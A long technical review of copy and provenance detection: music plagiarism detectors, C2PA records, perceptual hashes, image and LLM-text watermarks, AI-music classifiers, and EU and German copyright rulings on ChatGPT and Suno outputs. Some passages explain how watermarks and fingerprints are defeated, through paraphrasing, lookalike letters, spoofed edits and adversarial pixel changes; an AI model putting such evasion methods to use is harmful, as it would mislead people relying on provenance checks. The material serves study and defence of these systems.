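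The wrong matches are a weaker test than expected for their number. Koutsikos and colleagues chose the hard ones by their closeness in CLEWS's embedding space, which makes them especially hard for the CLEWS threshold and may exaggerate the classifier's advantage. All the wrong matches also come from the same small set of songs. The benchmark has no large group of independent songs in one style, such as twelve-bar blues tunes by musicians who never heard each other. Those are the songs a plagiarism detector is most likely to flag unfairly.

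Kim and colleagues generated 994 instrumental parts with their own model, searched its training data for the closest matches, and judged by ear every part that any of four detectors had flagged. One detector, CLEWS, flagged 60 parts. Of these, 22 were real copies (a precision of 37%), 28 were unrelated to their supposed matches, and 10 shared only commonplace material such as a stock chord progression. CLEWS found 22 of the 32 copies that the listeners confirmed, while the team's own detector, musicDNA, found 29 with a precision of 49%. These rates depend partly on the thresholds, which the researchers set to flag a fixed share of the parts, and the three listeners all co-wrote the study. Nearly all the confirmed copies also closely matched a particular recording, so the test provides little evidence about tunes copied in a new style.

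Court records could supply better negatives, meaning pairs of songs that should not match. *MelodySim* describes a collection of song pairs from 116 copyright cases, including 66 cases in which the court denied the claim. Those songs were similar enough for someone to sue over, which makes them much harder to tell apart than random pairs. The collection stores the songs as MIDI files and scores, so testing CLEWS would require finding the recordings. Courts also deny claims for reasons other than independent creation, so someone would need to check each case before using it as a negative.

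## Provenance checks on images and text

A provenance check links a file to its record of origin, whereas the music detectors above compare two works for resemblance. Designers of a provenance check have to decide how much a file can change before it loses that link. They can choose among three technologies, which tolerate very different amounts of change.

| Check | What links the file to its origin | What it usually survives |
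|---|---|---|
| Cryptographic hash in a signed record | A fingerprint of the exact bytes | No change to the content |
| Perceptual fingerprint | A code computed from how the content looks or sounds | New formats, resizing, recompression |
| Watermark | A signal hidden in the pixels or the choice of words | Format changes and some editing |

### How records come loose from their files

Each signed record in the C2PA coalition's standard contains statements about the content, a claim that connects them to the signer, and a digital signature (C2PA, 2025). Every standard record must include exactly one hard binding, a statement containing a cryptographic hash that ties the record to the file. Any change to the bytes, such as brightening a photo or saving it again as a JPEG, breaks this link. An editing program that supports the standard can preserve the history by signing a new record that lists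 the old file as an ingredient.

A valid record shows that the signer is on a trusted list and that nobody has altered the file since it was signed, but not that the signer's statements are true.

Platforms often break the link unintentionally by displaying resized or recompressed versions of uploads. A user can then look up the lost record in a registry with a soft binding, which is a perceptual fingerprint or a watermark. The standard doesn't let a soft binding replace the hard binding, and C2PA recommends that a person review any record that a fingerprint search returns. When Kazempourradi and colleagues checked the coalition's list of soft-binding algorithms in September 2026, it had 44 watermarks and nine fingerprints. Only one fingerprint, the ISCC code, was an open standard.

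### How a perceptual hash works

PDQ, a perceptual hash from Meta, turns a picture into 256 bits:

1. Reduce. The program converts the picture to greyscale, smooths it and shrinks it to 64 × 64 pixels.
2. Transform. It describes the small picture as a sum of wave patterns, from broad to fine, and keeps the strengths of 256 broad ones.
3. Threshold. It finds the median of the 256 strengths and writes 1 for each strength above it and 0 for the rest.
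4. Compare. It counts the positions where two codes differ, which is called the Hamming distance.

Suppose there were only four strengths: 9, −2, 4 and −7. The median is 1, so the code is 1010. Recompressing the picture might change the strengths to 8, −1, 5 and −6. The median is now 2, but the code is still 1010. Raising the contrast multiplies all the strengths and their median by about the same factor, so it barely changes the code either.

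The PDQ hashes of two unrelated pictures should differ in about 128 of their 256 bits. vPDQ, which applies PDQ to video frames, counts two frames as close if at most 31 bits differ. If the bits were independent coin flips, that would be 12 standard deviations below the average for unrelated pictures, so accidental matches would essentially never happen. Real pictures are less random because many share a layout, such as a product on a white background.

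Mirroring defeats the method because it reverses the sign of every wave pattern whose right half is the negative of its left half. Half the patterns are like this, so about half the bits flip, and the mirrored copy differs from the original by about as many bits as an unrelated picture would. Cropping does similar damage because it moves and enlarges everything that remains.

Learned copy detectors such as SSCD replace these fixed steps with a neural network trained on altered copies, and neural audio fingerprints do the same for sound.

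### What image fingerprints catch

Kazempourradi and colleagues altered 2,000 registered product photographs in 35 ways each and searched for them among 98,985 images. In the table's last column, a copy counts as found only if the right image ranked first and its score passed a threshold set to allow one false match in ten million comparisons.

| Method | Right image ranked first | Found at the strict threshold |
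|---|---|---|
| ISCC image code, 64 bits | 55.8% | 42.7% |
| PDQ | 57.9% | 49.5% |
| PDQ, also testing flipped and rotated queries | 62.3% | 54.6% |
| DINOv2-B, a general image embedding | 87.2% | 65.0% |
| SSCD | 92.9% | 71.2% |
| ISC21, winner of a copy-detection contest | 91.9% | 75.5% |

All the methods handled recompression, resizing and most colour changes almost perfectly. After a crop that kept 70% of each side, SSCD still ranked the right image first 98% of the time, and PDQ never did. Overlays were the hardest change for every method. When the researchers placed the picture at half size on another photograph, the best method found 58% of the copies, and when they placed it in a screenshot, the best found 18%. The perceptual hashes found none in either test, since a single code for the whole image mostly describes the new surroundings.

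These averages depend on the mix of changes. On a platform where people mostly recompress and resize pictures, PDQ would do nearly as well as SSCD. A commercial service may not be able to use SSCD or ISC21, because both were trained on data restricted to non-commercial use.

### Near-copies that count as different products

The method mattered less than what counted as the same picture. The product catalogue contained many near-copies, such as the same artwork on cases for different phones or the same ring with a different stone. Kazempourradi and colleagues removed these before the main test. When they left them in and counted them as different works, no method found more than 24% of the altered copies at a threshold that allowed 1% of unregistered pictures to match. A threshold strict enough to reject the near-copies also rejected most of the altered copies.

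A second check lined up small details in the two pictures. It didn't raise the share of copies found for the same number of false matches, because two phone cases with the same artwork also have the same details.

Embeddings match recoloured versions of a photograph much more often than hashes do. SSCD matched 139 of 216 such queries to the original, while PDQ matched 31. These matches help someone looking for stolen artwork, but they would lead a provenance service to attach one product's record to another. Kazempourradi and colleagues recommend that a service decide what it is looking for and, if that is the same artwork, register all the variants as one entry.

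### Collisions that attackers build

Apple developed NeuralHash, a perceptual hash computed by a neural network, to detect known images of child sexual abuse. In 2022, Struppek and colleagues showed that imperceptible changes to an image could make its hash match that of a different image or no longer match that of the original. *Provenance Detection for AI-Generated Images* (2025) adds that NeuralHash had no system to prevent such attacks.

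Accidental collisions are much rarer. *Double Down on Defense* (2026), a paper on protecting images against evasion, reports no collisions between unrelated pictures in its tests of NeuralHash and SSCD. But a false-match rate measured on ordinary pictures is of little use for predicting how often pictures will match when an attacker has chosen and altered them to do so.

Newer detectors have the same weakness. Kazempourradi and colleagues tested whether an attacker who knows the fingerprinting method could make an unrelated image match a registered one. Changing each pixel by at most 4 of 256 brightness levels was enough for 87% of images against ISC21 and 60% against SSCD. Against PDQ, the attack succeeded only 6% of the time, even with changes of up to 16 levels, which are often visible. They used a looser threshold than the one in the table above, so the rates would be somewhat lower in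 a strict system.

PDQ did much worse at recognising altered copies of registered pictures, missing 97% of them after changes of up to 8 levels. Changes of 2 levels defeated all the learned detectors every time. A match or a missed match therefore can't settle a dispute in which somebody has a motive to cheat.

Publishing a fingerprint can also reveal information about the picture. Kazempourradi and colleagues trained a network to rebuild small thumbnails from published embeddings, and the thumbnails had recognisable colours, layouts and types of object. When the code was scrambled with a secret key, a decoder trained without that key recovered nothing useful.

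### Watermarks in pictures

An image watermark changes the pixels slightly to encode a number, which a service can look up in its repository. It works only on copies made after somebody added it, but it survives some changes that prevent a fingerprint from matching.

Kazempourradi and colleagues tested a watermark and a fingerprint on the same altered pictures. TrustMark, an openly licensed watermark, recovered the right number from 62% of the copies, and the fingerprint, made with the smaller version of DINOv2, identified 61%. At least one of them succeeded on 69%. The watermark worked better on copies with noise or added text, while the fingerprint worked better on copies with padding or slight rotations. Neither worked on large crops or screenshots.

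Reading the mark can also give false matches unless the service checks the number. TrustMark's built-in detector reported a mark in 5.9% to 15.3% of unmarked images, depending on the version. The detector corrects errors in the 100 bits it reads, so it sometimes turns random bits into a valid code when they are close enough to one. Requiring at least 74 of the 100 bits to match the expected code removed every false match in the test. If unmarked images give random bits, the chance of a false match under this rule is less than one in a million for each expected code.

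Adding a watermark is itself a transformation. It changed the ISCC code so much that 62% of marked pictures no longer matched their unmarked originals, compared with 0.3% for PDQ. A service that uses both watermarks and fingerprints should therefore compute the fingerprint after adding the watermark.

### How a text watermark works

A watermark in plain text has to be in the choice of words, because there are no pixels to adjust and a text file has no room for an embedded record. Before a language model picks each token, a program uses a secret key to divide the vocabulary at random into a green half and a red half, then makes the green tokens somewhat more likely. In the best-known version, KGW, the split depends on the previous token. A detector with the key can recreate every split and count the green tokens without running the model.

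Unmarked text should be about half green. For a text of *T* tokens with *G* green ones, the z-score measures how far the count is above that, in standard deviations:

z = (G − T/2) / √(T/4)

If 150 of 200 tokens are green, z = (150 − 100)/√50, or about 7.1. Unmarked text scores above 2.33 only 1% of the time, so a score of 7.1 is very strong evidence of the watermark.

Suppose someone rewords half the tokens. If they replace the second half of the text, the first half still has about 75 green tokens and the new half has about 50 by chance. That total of 125 gives a z-score of 3.5, so the detector still flags the text. If the changes are scattered at random, a token keeps its original colour for certain only if both it and the token before it are unchanged. About 50 tokens then keep the signal, and on average 37.5 of them are green. The other 150 tokens include about 75 green ones by chance.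 The z-score falls to 1.8, and the detector misses the text.

A watermark survives rewording better in longer texts because the z-score grows with the square root of the number of tokens. The same scattered rewording of a 400-token text would leave a z-score of 2.5, just above the threshold. Using one fixed green list for every position also makes the watermark more robust, since replacing a token then affects only that token, but an outsider can work out a fixed list more easily.

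### Detection after paraphrasing and translation

*Tracing Provenance and Detecting Tampering with Complementary LLM Watermarks* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared four existing watermarks on text from two small open models, using two sets of prompts. Each detector read the first 300 tokens and had a false-match rate of 1%. Before any rewording, each detector recognised at least 99% of the marked texts. The ranges in the table cover the four combinations of model and prompts.

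| Watermark | How it chooses the green list | Found after paraphrase | Found after translation to French and back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unigram | One fixed list | 90–98% | 78–97% |
| KGW | From the previous token | 78–86% | 76–91% |
| SynthID | From the previous token, in 30 rounds | 85–91% | 94–96% |
| SIR | From the meaning of the preceding text | 80–90% | 70–83% |

These rates are high, but the paraphrasing program changed either the words or their order, never both at once, so a thorough rewrite would probably remove more of the signal. Feng and colleagues also cite a proof that no watermark can withstand unlimited rewriting.

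### Watermarks tied to meaning

SIR chooses the green list from an embedding of the text so far. A paraphrase of that text should have nearly the same embedding, so the detector should recreate nearly the same list. But if the paraphraser also replaces the next token with a synonym, the synonym may not be on the green list.

A watermark can survive paraphrasing by marking whole sentences. For example, a model could resample each sentence until its embedding falls in a region that a secret key marks as allowed. The embedding of a faithful paraphrase should stay in the same region, but the extra drafts would slow generation.

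In tests by Feng and colleagues, SIR did no better than the simpler watermarks, and it had the lowest detection rate after translation in three of the four combinations. But they ran SIR with a weaker preference for green tokens than KGW and Unigram, so these results don't show that tying a watermark to meaning is a bad idea.

### Looking up a provider's stored outputs

A provider could store everything its model writes instead of watermarking it. To check a suspicious text, it would search the store for the closest match, using shingles to find copied wording and embeddings to find paraphrases. This doesn't affect the model's word choices, and there is no hidden signal for a paraphraser to remove.

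False matches would be the main difficulty. A provider with ten billion stored answers would need a false-match rate of one in a trillion comparisons to average one false match per hundred human-written texts. Matching short factual answers can't meet that standard, because many people will write the same sentence independently. Matching by embeddings would add the kind of false matches that Li and colleagues found in web text.

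The method also covers only providers that keep such a store, so there is nothing to search when someone runs an open model at home. Storing every answer long enough to be useful creates a privacy risk. But a lookup's large advantage over a watermark is that it returns the original answer, so a person can read the two versions side by side.

### False words with a genuine attribution

A watermark that survives light editing also survives light edits that reverse the meaning. Suppose the 200-token text above contains the sentence "The treatment is safe for children", and someone inserts "not". The insertion adds one token and can change the colour of the next, so the z-score falls from 7.1 to 6.8 at worst. The detector still correctly finds the provider's watermark, even though the provider's model did not make that claim. Researchers call this piggyback spoofing.

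Feng and colleagues had a language model reverse the sentiment of watermarked texts while changing only a limited share of the words. They then tested whether the z-score could reveal the change, with a false positive rate of 1% on untouched texts. With KGW, the best of the four watermarks, the test detected 23.1% of the altered texts in the best setting and 2.4% in the worst. With SIR, it detected none in two of the four settings, presumably because SIR is designed to ignore small changes.

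*Defending LLM Watermarking Against Spoofing Attacks with Contrastive Representation Learning* (2025) gives an example in which an attack turned watermarked praise into harsh criticism, and the text still scored 0.85 on a measure based on the share of green words. A watermark tied to meaning may also miss such a change, because sentence embeddings often miss a reversal that depends on a few words, according to *A Reinforcement Learning Framework for Robust and Secure LLM Watermarking* (2025).

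One response is to train the embedding to change when the meaning changes but not when only the wording does, as the contrastive method in the 2025 paper attempts. This is the right goal, but the watermark still gives only one score, and a low score could mean either that someone changed the meaning or that the model never wrote the text.

Cocktail, a method by Feng and colleagues, puts two signals in every token. The sturdy signal depends on the previous token, so an edit disturbs only its neighbours. The fragile signal depends on all the text so far, so an edit disturbs everything after it. If the sturdy score is high and the fragile score is low, the text came from the model and somebody changed it. Cocktail detected 89.5% to 100% of altered texts with 1% false alarms. The version most resistant to paraphrasing still identified 83% to 92% of paraphrased texts as the model's work. *DualGuard*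 (2025) also embeds two signals, and aims to trace the altered text to its source.

Cocktail needs to convert text to a canonical form before it computes either signal, so it removes invisible characters, ignores capitals, standardizes spacing and replaces lookalike letters from other alphabets. When Feng and colleagues left this step out and swapped in lookalike letters, the detector attributed only 33.6% of texts to the model, although the texts would look the same to a reader. With the step in place, it attributed all of them and wrongly labelled 1% as altered. An earlier scheme, Bileve, signs the model's token numbers instead. Splitting the same text into tokens again can give different numbers, and Bileve's signature check failed on 91.1% of unchanged texts.

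However, the word "altered" covers both harmless edits and edits that change the meaning. Correcting a spelling mistake disturbs the fragile signal just as much as adding "not" in the same place. Accurately quoting a paragraph from the middle of an answer would also disturb it, because the detector wouldn't have the text before it. An edit near the end disturbs very little of the signal, so the detector may miss a false last sentence. Feng and colleagues suggest scoring the end of the text separately.

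Image fingerprints can also match after an edit that changes a picture's meaning. Kazempourradi and colleagues edited small regions of registered pictures, and SSCD still ranked the original first for 97.9% of the edited copies. When the edit covered only 1% of the picture, the score also passed the threshold 99% of the time, and an edit that small can change the number on a sign. The record that the service recovers contains the original's cryptographic hash, but comparing it with the copy's hash only shows that the bytes differ, which is also true after harmless recompression.

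A service that stores the original picture can line it up with an edited copy and highlight the differences. In the same study, this worked best for replaced text and worst for regions that a neural network had filled in to match their surroundings. Showing readers the differences next to the recovered record would help them much more than labeling the picture as having a known source.

### Classifiers that guess whether a work is AI-made

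AI detectors for music use a classifier to estimate, from features of the sound, how likely it is that a generator made a song. Unlike these other checks, they don't compare the song with a registered work or look for a mark that someone added, so they can wrongly flag a musician whose song doesn't resemble any particular artist's work.

Several musicians had to defend their work against suspicions of AI use in 2026. In April, the distributor TuneCore questioned whether the metal band Zao had used generative AI on its new EP, *Pillars*. The band published its recording sessions to show that it hadn't, but at first couldn't reach anyone at the company who could explain the decision, according to 凤凰网's *当“疑似AI”成为原罪，音乐人如何自证清白？* (2026), a Chinese report on such cases. TuneCore also flagged a song by the dancehall veteran Papa Michigan, who responded with a video of the studio and the musicians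 who had played on it, according to the Jamaica Gleaner's *AI false positive becoming more common in music* (2026).

Boisvert (2026), in *False Positives from AI Detection Tools Threaten the Indie Musicians*, names four tools with a record of false positives: SubmitHub, Let's Submit, TrackVerifier and ACRCloud. The tools wrongly flag electronic music most often, including tracks from the 1980s, and drum machines, synthetic sounds and altered vocals seem to trigger the flags. This makes sense if a classifier has learned to associate very regular or synthetic sound with generators. Because the errors fall mostly on certain genres, an average error rate would understate the risk for a darkwave band.

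Even a low error rate affects many people on a large platform. The streaming service Deezer receives about 90,000 fully AI-generated songs a day, and such songs made up more than half of its uploads at the June peak. If a platform received a similar number of human-made songs and wrongly flagged 1% of them, it would flag about 900 a day. King (2026) warns in *Human Enough?* that platforms can treat detectors' estimates as verdicts.

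People make the same mistake without software. When the musician Lee Neitzel asked 210 strangers to review his new version of a song he had released in 2010, about 10% of the responses mentioned AI.

A musician accused of copying can point out differences between the two songs. When a classifier flags a song, there is no second song to compare, so Zao and Papa Michigan had to show how they made their music. A platform that uses these scores should have a person look at session files or similar evidence before it blocks a release. A signed record made during recording could also help, but many independent musicians won't have one, and that shouldn't count against them.

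## What the law treats as a copy

To decide whether a changed work counts as a copy, judges compare it with the original and ask whether it still contains something the first author created. In the EU, they ask whether people can recognise that creative part despite the changes. Copyright law has no list of changes that a copy can undergo and still count as one. Recognisability is the closest thing it has to an invariance, though it depends on a judgment that nobody can fully write as a rule for a program.

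### Recognisable elements in EU law

Under EU law, even a very short sample of a recording can infringe the rights of whoever produced the recording, unless the sample's user has altered it so much that it is unrecognisable to the ear. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, set this test in 2019, according to *CJEU Grand Chamber rules on music sampling and pastiche* (2026), an article from the EU advice service IP Helpdesk. In 1997, the producer Moses Pelham had looped two seconds of Kraftwerk's 1977 recording "Metall auf Metall" throughout a new song, and members of the group sued.

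Listeners can recognise a sample after much larger changes than an ordinary audio fingerprint can handle. Speeding up a sample by 3% breaks most hashes made from pairs of peaks, but listeners would still recognise it. So if a fingerprint fails to match a sample, that is no evidence that the sample is legally safe.

In December 2025, the CJEU gave a more general rule in two joined cases about furniture. The manufacturer Asplund had accused the retailer Mio of copying its dining tables, and the manufacturer USM had accused the retailer konektra of copying its modular furniture. According to the CJEU's press release, *Copyright protection for utilitarian objects is subject to the same requirements* (2025), a court must determine whether creative elements of the protected work are recognisable in the other object. It doesn't matter whether the two objects make the same overall impression. That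 test belongs to design law, according to codozasady.pl's *New rules of the game in copyright protection for designs*.

Most detectors reduce two whole works to one score, so they measure something closer to overall impression. MinHash, for example, gives a very low score when a long article quotes a short passage in full, even though the passage is recognisable. Two songs in the same style can have nearby embeddings and share no creative element. A detector that followed the EU test would look for the best matching part of each work, as suffix arrays and local alignment do, and then decide whether that part is creative.

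The second step is much harder. Elements are creative when they reflect an author's free choices and show their personality. Choices dictated by a technical constraint don't count, and an author who builds on existing material owns only what they added.

### Substantial similarity in US law

In US copyright cases, a plaintiff has to show that the defendant had access to the work and that the new work is substantially similar to its protected parts, as *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright* explains. Before comparing the works, courts filter out what nobody can own, such as facts, ideas and the stock elements of a genre.

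Filtering out stock features before comparing two works can greatly change the result. Suppose two songs share 12 of 20 features, or 60%. If ten of the shared features are stock ones, such as common chords and a standard drum pattern, the songs share only two of the remaining ten, or 20%. Judges don't count features like this, but a detector that skips the filtering makes the same mistake as one that matches two news items because both carry the same licence notice.

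The amount of protected material left also determines how close a copy must be to infringe. A news report that mainly conveys facts has "thin" protection, so only near-identical copying infringes. A novel has "thick" protection, and a retelling in new words can infringe if it keeps the distinctive characters and narrative structure. The threshold therefore varies from work to work, whereas most detectors apply one threshold to everything. The CJEU, by contrast, holds that a work's degree of originality is irrelevant to infringement. The practical difference may be small, since a work with little originality contains few creative elements to recognise in a copy.

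Two lawsuits alleged that Ed Sheeran's "Thinking Out Loud" copied Marvin Gaye's "Let's Get It On", and they failed for different reasons. In 2023, a New York jury found that Sheeran and his co-writer had created their song independently. The other suit never reached a jury. In *Structured Asset Sales v. Sheeran* (2024), a federal appeals court held that Gaye's four-chord sequence was too common to protect, even in combination with its syncopated rhythm. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2025. The appeals court also limited the comparison to the sheet music on file at the Copyright Office, which left out much of what listeners hear on Gaye's recording and what a detector that compares recordings would include.

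Independent creation defeats a claim however similar the works are, because infringement requires copying. The CJEU's furniture judgment has the same effect. A court has to find that the work really was created independently, and the mere possibility isn't enough. The evidence is about people, such as who had heard which song and what the early drafts looked like. Evidence like this is why the Bee Gees won *Selle v. Gibb* despite the similar melodies.

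With AI output, access is easier to establish, because the developer can search the training data for the song. But the search has to recognise other versions, because a model can learn a melody from an amateur cover that a search for the original recording would miss.

### Altered lyrics from ChatGPT

GEMA, the German society that licenses music for composers, lyricists and publishers, brought the first European cases that apply these ideas to generated text and music. The Munich Regional Court decided the first on 11 November 2025, as Meese (2025) describes in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI*. GEMA had asked ChatGPT for the lyrics of nine German songs, using simple prompts such as a request to reproduce the chorus of "Atemlos". ChatGPT returned some lyrics exactly and others with small changes.

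The court upheld the copyright claim for all nine songs despite the small changes. A filter that blocks only exact copies would have let through some of the text at issue. GEMA lost only its personality rights claim, in which it objected that ChatGPT had attributed altered lyrics to the original writers.

### Six compositions from Suno

The same court decided GEMA's case against Suno on 31 July 2026. It concerned six compositions: "Rasputin", "Daddy Cool", "Forever Young", "Big in Japan", the refrain of "Mambo No. 5", and "Atemlos durch die Nacht", whose lyrics had featured in the ChatGPT case. GEMA made no claim about the recordings or, this time, the lyrics. Audio fingerprinting would probably have found no match, because Suno had generated new sound.

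According to the judgment of the Munich Regional Court I (2026), GEMA's staff and lawyers gave Suno each song's original lyrics, its title and a style such as "Disco, late 70s", but no melody, harmony or rhythm. They entered the same prompt 4 times for "Mambo No. 5", 8 for "Rasputin", 12 for "Forever Young", 14 for "Daddy Cool", 124 for "Big in Japan" and 176 for "Atemlos durch die Nacht". For each song, GEMA submitted the output that showed the copying most clearly.

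The judges applied the standard of an average music listener. They counted themselves as such listeners and refused to appoint an expert, but they also compared the scores section by section. They found all six songs recognisable despite many changes. The table lists some of these changes and what a detector would need in order to ignore them.

| Change in Suno's output | Song | What a detector would need |
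|---|---|---|
| Chorus in another key, with partly new harmony | "Rasputin" | A search over all keys, plus tolerance for new chords |
| Most of the accompaniment missing | "Rasputin" | A comparison of the melody alone |
| Beat doubled and intro longer | "Forever Young" | Local alignment that can skip the intro |
| Bridge melody one and a half bars early | "Atemlos durch die Nacht" | Local alignment, or a search over shifts in time |
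| Bass note an octave lower, with an extra note in each bar | "Mambo No. 5" | Pitch classes, plus tolerance for added notes |

An exact rule such as Malandro's would miss all six copies, because one added note is enough to prevent a match. In the chorus of "Rasputin", Suno's version works as a lower second voice to the original tune, and the judges still heard the original in it. But Malandro's program treats a harmony line within a song as new material. Both decisions are reasonable, because a developer cleaning training data and a judge protecting a composer have different purposes.

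The court's reasoning doesn't fit the furniture judgment perfectly. According to an analysis published by Conventus Law, the judges adopted the CJEU's rule of comparing details instead of overall impressions. But they also relied on the listener experiencing the same emotional arc and on the overall effect being unchanged, which sounds a lot like comparing overall impressions. The close match between the melodies would probably have been enough on its own.

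GEMA used 176 prompts and chose the clearest output. Suno returns two tracks per prompt, so GEMA had up to 352 tracks to choose from, and the best of many attempts will look more similar to the original than a typical one. This effect is far too small to explain these matches. If a melody had four equally likely options for each next note, a given 20-note phrase would recur by chance about once in 270 billion attempts (4¹⁹), so the chance of a match in 352 attempts would be about one in 780 million. Real melodies are more predictable than that, and the lyrics fix where the stresses fall, but the outputs followed the originals through several sections. Morrison Foerster's *Munich Regional Court Finds Unlicensed AI Music Training Infringing* reports that the court ruled out chance because the matches were so long and complex, and this seems right.

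The selection doesn't show how often an ordinary user would receive a copy. GEMA said that other outputs also infringed but didn't put them in evidence. As a result, the court rejected its argument that users can call up a song whenever they choose, because a match may take 176 attempts. The court still held that Suno had communicated the songs to the public, because a service with 2.2 million visitors a month would reach many people even at that rate.

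### Appeals and the pending EU case

Neither judgment is final. OpenAI has appealed to the Munich Higher Regional Court, according to GEMA's *Court rules in favour of music creators*. In August, Simmons & Simmons' *GEMA v Suno AI* (2026) noted that Suno could appeal too.

The CJEU is also considering its first case on generative AI, *Like Company v Google* (C-250/25). A Hungarian publisher complains that Google's chatbot Gemini retrieved its news articles and reused them in answers. Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advises the court, gave his opinion on 3 November 2026. The CJEU's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), the Spanish press release, summarises his view that publishers own their form of expression but not the facts they report. In his view, an answer can infringe if it reuses the article's expression so recognisably that the reader no longer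 needs the original. Unlawful access to the article, such as by getting round a paywall, also counts against the provider.

The opinion concerns a special right for press publishers, so it may not carry over to songs or novels. It would add the condition that the answer replaces the original for the reader, which no similarity score measures. A two-sentence answer and a ten-paragraph answer could both contain one recognisable phrase, but only the longer one is likely to make the article unnecessary. The opinion doesn't bind the judges, and in late November Digital Policy Alert's *Lawsuit on unauthorised use of press publications in AI chatbot outputs* still listed the case as under deliberation.

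### What a similarity score leaves out

A detector can find material that two works share, but it can't determine whether anyone owns that material. The verse of "Rasputin" resembles the folk song "Kâtibim", and the Munich judgment prints the folk melody underneath the other two melodies. The judges found the creativity of "Rasputin" in its combination of a folk-like verse and a new chorus. A program that matched only the verse couldn't determine whether the source was the folk song or "Rasputin".

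*We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright* suggests that generative models could help identify generic material, since an element that appears in many works is probably generic. But a hit song also appears many times, and popularity alone doesn't remove protection. A filter based on this idea would have to count independent works instead of copies, so it would need good deduplication first. An expression can also become generic over time, as it becomes a standard element of its genre.

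A filter also cannot tell from the content whether the rights holder has given permission. Two weeks after the judgment, Suno announced a licensing deal with the music company BMG. A deal like this can make an output lawful without any change to the music. Quotation causes a similar problem. A review and a pirated page may contain the same paragraph, and a filter that sees only that paragraph has to treat them alike.

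Parody and imitation are harder still, because they have to resemble their source. In April 2026, the CJEU defined pastiche, an exception under EU law, in a ruling on the Kraftwerk dispute. IP Helpdesk explains that a pastiche evokes an existing work, differs recognisably from it, and enters into an artistic or creative dialogue with it that people can recognise. The creator doesn't have to prove that they intended a pastiche, so a court can decide from the new work. German courts still have to decide whether the disputed Pelham song qualifies. In principle a classifier could attempt the same judgment, but a similarity score is no substitute, because it rises both for a lazy copy and for a parody that quotes its target closely.

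### Whether a memorized work is a copy

*We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright*, which discusses mainly US law, argues that researchers and courts have confused memorization with copyright infringement. Memorization isn't enough for infringement, because models also memorize phone numbers and stock images that copyright doesn't protect. An image can also infringe without being memorized, such as a generated picture of a recognisable Super Mario in a scene that no training image contains. Measures of near-verbatim copying therefore miss much of what the law covers for works with broad ("thick") protection.

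The paper also argues that extracting a work from a model doesn't prove that the model contains a copy. A PDF reader can open any PDF without knowing what is in it, whereas someone trying to extract a passage from a model often starts by giving it the opening words. An encrypted file whose key nobody has contains all the information in the original, but it arguably isn't a copy. Researchers have reconstructed pictures from scans of people's brains, but that doesn't establish that the brains contain copies of the pictures.

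In both cases, the Munich judges concluded from the matching outputs that the model had memorized the songs, and they treated the memorized songs themselves as reproductions. In the Suno case, they added that the stored version doesn't have to be exact, comparing it to an MP3 file, which discards detail but still counts as a copy. Suno argued that its parameters could not hold even 1% of its training data. The court answered that GEMA's claim covered only the storage of these six songs, and that models retain the works that occur most often in their training data.

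The paper's objection about prior knowledge is weaker in these cases than in most extraction research. GEMA gave Suno the words of each song but none of the music, so the melody must have come from the model. Two of the paper's other questions deserve more attention. One is whether the similarity persists across different prompts, which GEMA's evidence can't show because its prompts were identical. The other is whether Suno would produce similar output without access to the original. A researcher could test this by giving Suno the lyrics of comparable songs it had never trained on and checking how often the results resembled the real tunes.

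By contrast, the English High Court found in *Getty Images v Stability AI* that the image generator Stable Diffusion did not store or reproduce Getty's pictures, as IPKat's *Lost in (incidental) memorization* reports. The Court of Appeal had scheduled a hearing in the case for 10 November 2026.

This disagreement matters less for output filters than for the models behind them. The paper recommends judging outputs, and the Munich court found Suno's outputs infringing because the songs were recognisable in them. But if the Munich court is right about the model, filtering outputs isn't enough, and a developer would have to prevent memorization during training. The court also held that if developers can't prevent memorization, the EU's exception for text and data mining doesn't cover training on protected works at all. Szpunar believes the exception generally covers training. He also advised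 the CJEU not to answer the training questions in the *Like Company* case, because nothing shows that Google trained on the publisher's articles. If the judges follow that advice, this conflict will remain until another case reaches them.

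## What each added invariance costs

Adding an invariance lets a detector catch more altered copies, but it also makes the detector treat more distinct works as the same. Researchers have studied this trade-off most closely in image classifiers.

### Two ways to fool a classifier

An adversarial example is an input designed to make a model give a wrong answer. The familiar kind exploits excess sensitivity, so the model's answer changes even though the picture's meaning doesn't. The opposite kind exploits excess invariance by changing the picture's meaning in a way that leaves the model's answer the same. In copy detection, excess sensitivity causes missed matches and excess invariance causes false matches.

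*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) defines both kinds of adversarial example by comparing a classifier *f* with an oracle *O* that gives the true label, in practice a group of people. The definitions start from a picture *x* that the classifier labels correctly and a changed version *x\** within a distance ε of it, measured for example by the number of changed pixels.

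- *x\** is a sensitivity-based adversarial example if f(x\*) ≠ f(x). The definition assumes that such a small change doesn't alter the true label.
- *x\** is an invariance-based adversarial example if f(x\*) = f(x) but O(x\*) is a different, valid label from O(x).

The assumption in the first definition often fails because simple distances don't measure similarity in meaning. Suppose a detector compares melodies by counting the positions where their pitches differ. "Twinkle, Twinkle, Little Star" moved up a semitone differs from the original in all seven notes of its first line, while C C D D E E D, a different tune, differs in only five. A detector that tolerates four changed notes correctly rejects the different tune but fails to match the transposed copy. To match the copy, it has to tolerate seven changed notes, and then it matches every seven-note melody.

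Tramèr and colleagues call a distance aligned with the oracle if everything with the same label as *x* is closer to *x* than anything with a different label. They prove that constructing an aligned distance is as hard as solving the classification task perfectly, because with such a distance you could copy the label of the nearest labelled example and always be right. So we shouldn't expect a simple similarity measure to settle which works are copies.

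Even an aligned distance would only rank the right works first. A copy detector also needs a single threshold that suits every work, and CLaMP3 had no such threshold on the Lakh files.

### What happened in the experiments

Tramèr and colleagues tested the trade-off on MNIST, a collection of small greyscale pictures of handwritten digits. For each of 100 pictures, their program found a similar picture of a different digit and changed the original towards it. Forty people labelled the results. For 55 of the 100 pictures, changing about 25 pixels was enough to make at least 70% of the labellers agree on a new digit.

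On the successful changes, an ordinary classifier agreed with the people 80% of the time. Five classifiers built to resist small changes agreed only 27% to 58% of the time because they kept giving the old answer.

One digit classifier came with a proof that, for 87% of the test pictures, it would keep giving the original, correct label as long as no pixel's brightness changed by more than 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. On 100 pictures changed within that limit, it gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people only 63% of the time. On 50 pictures that one of the researchers altered by hand, it agreed with people 12% of the time. The proof was correct, but the label it guaranteed was often wrong because people now saw a different digit.

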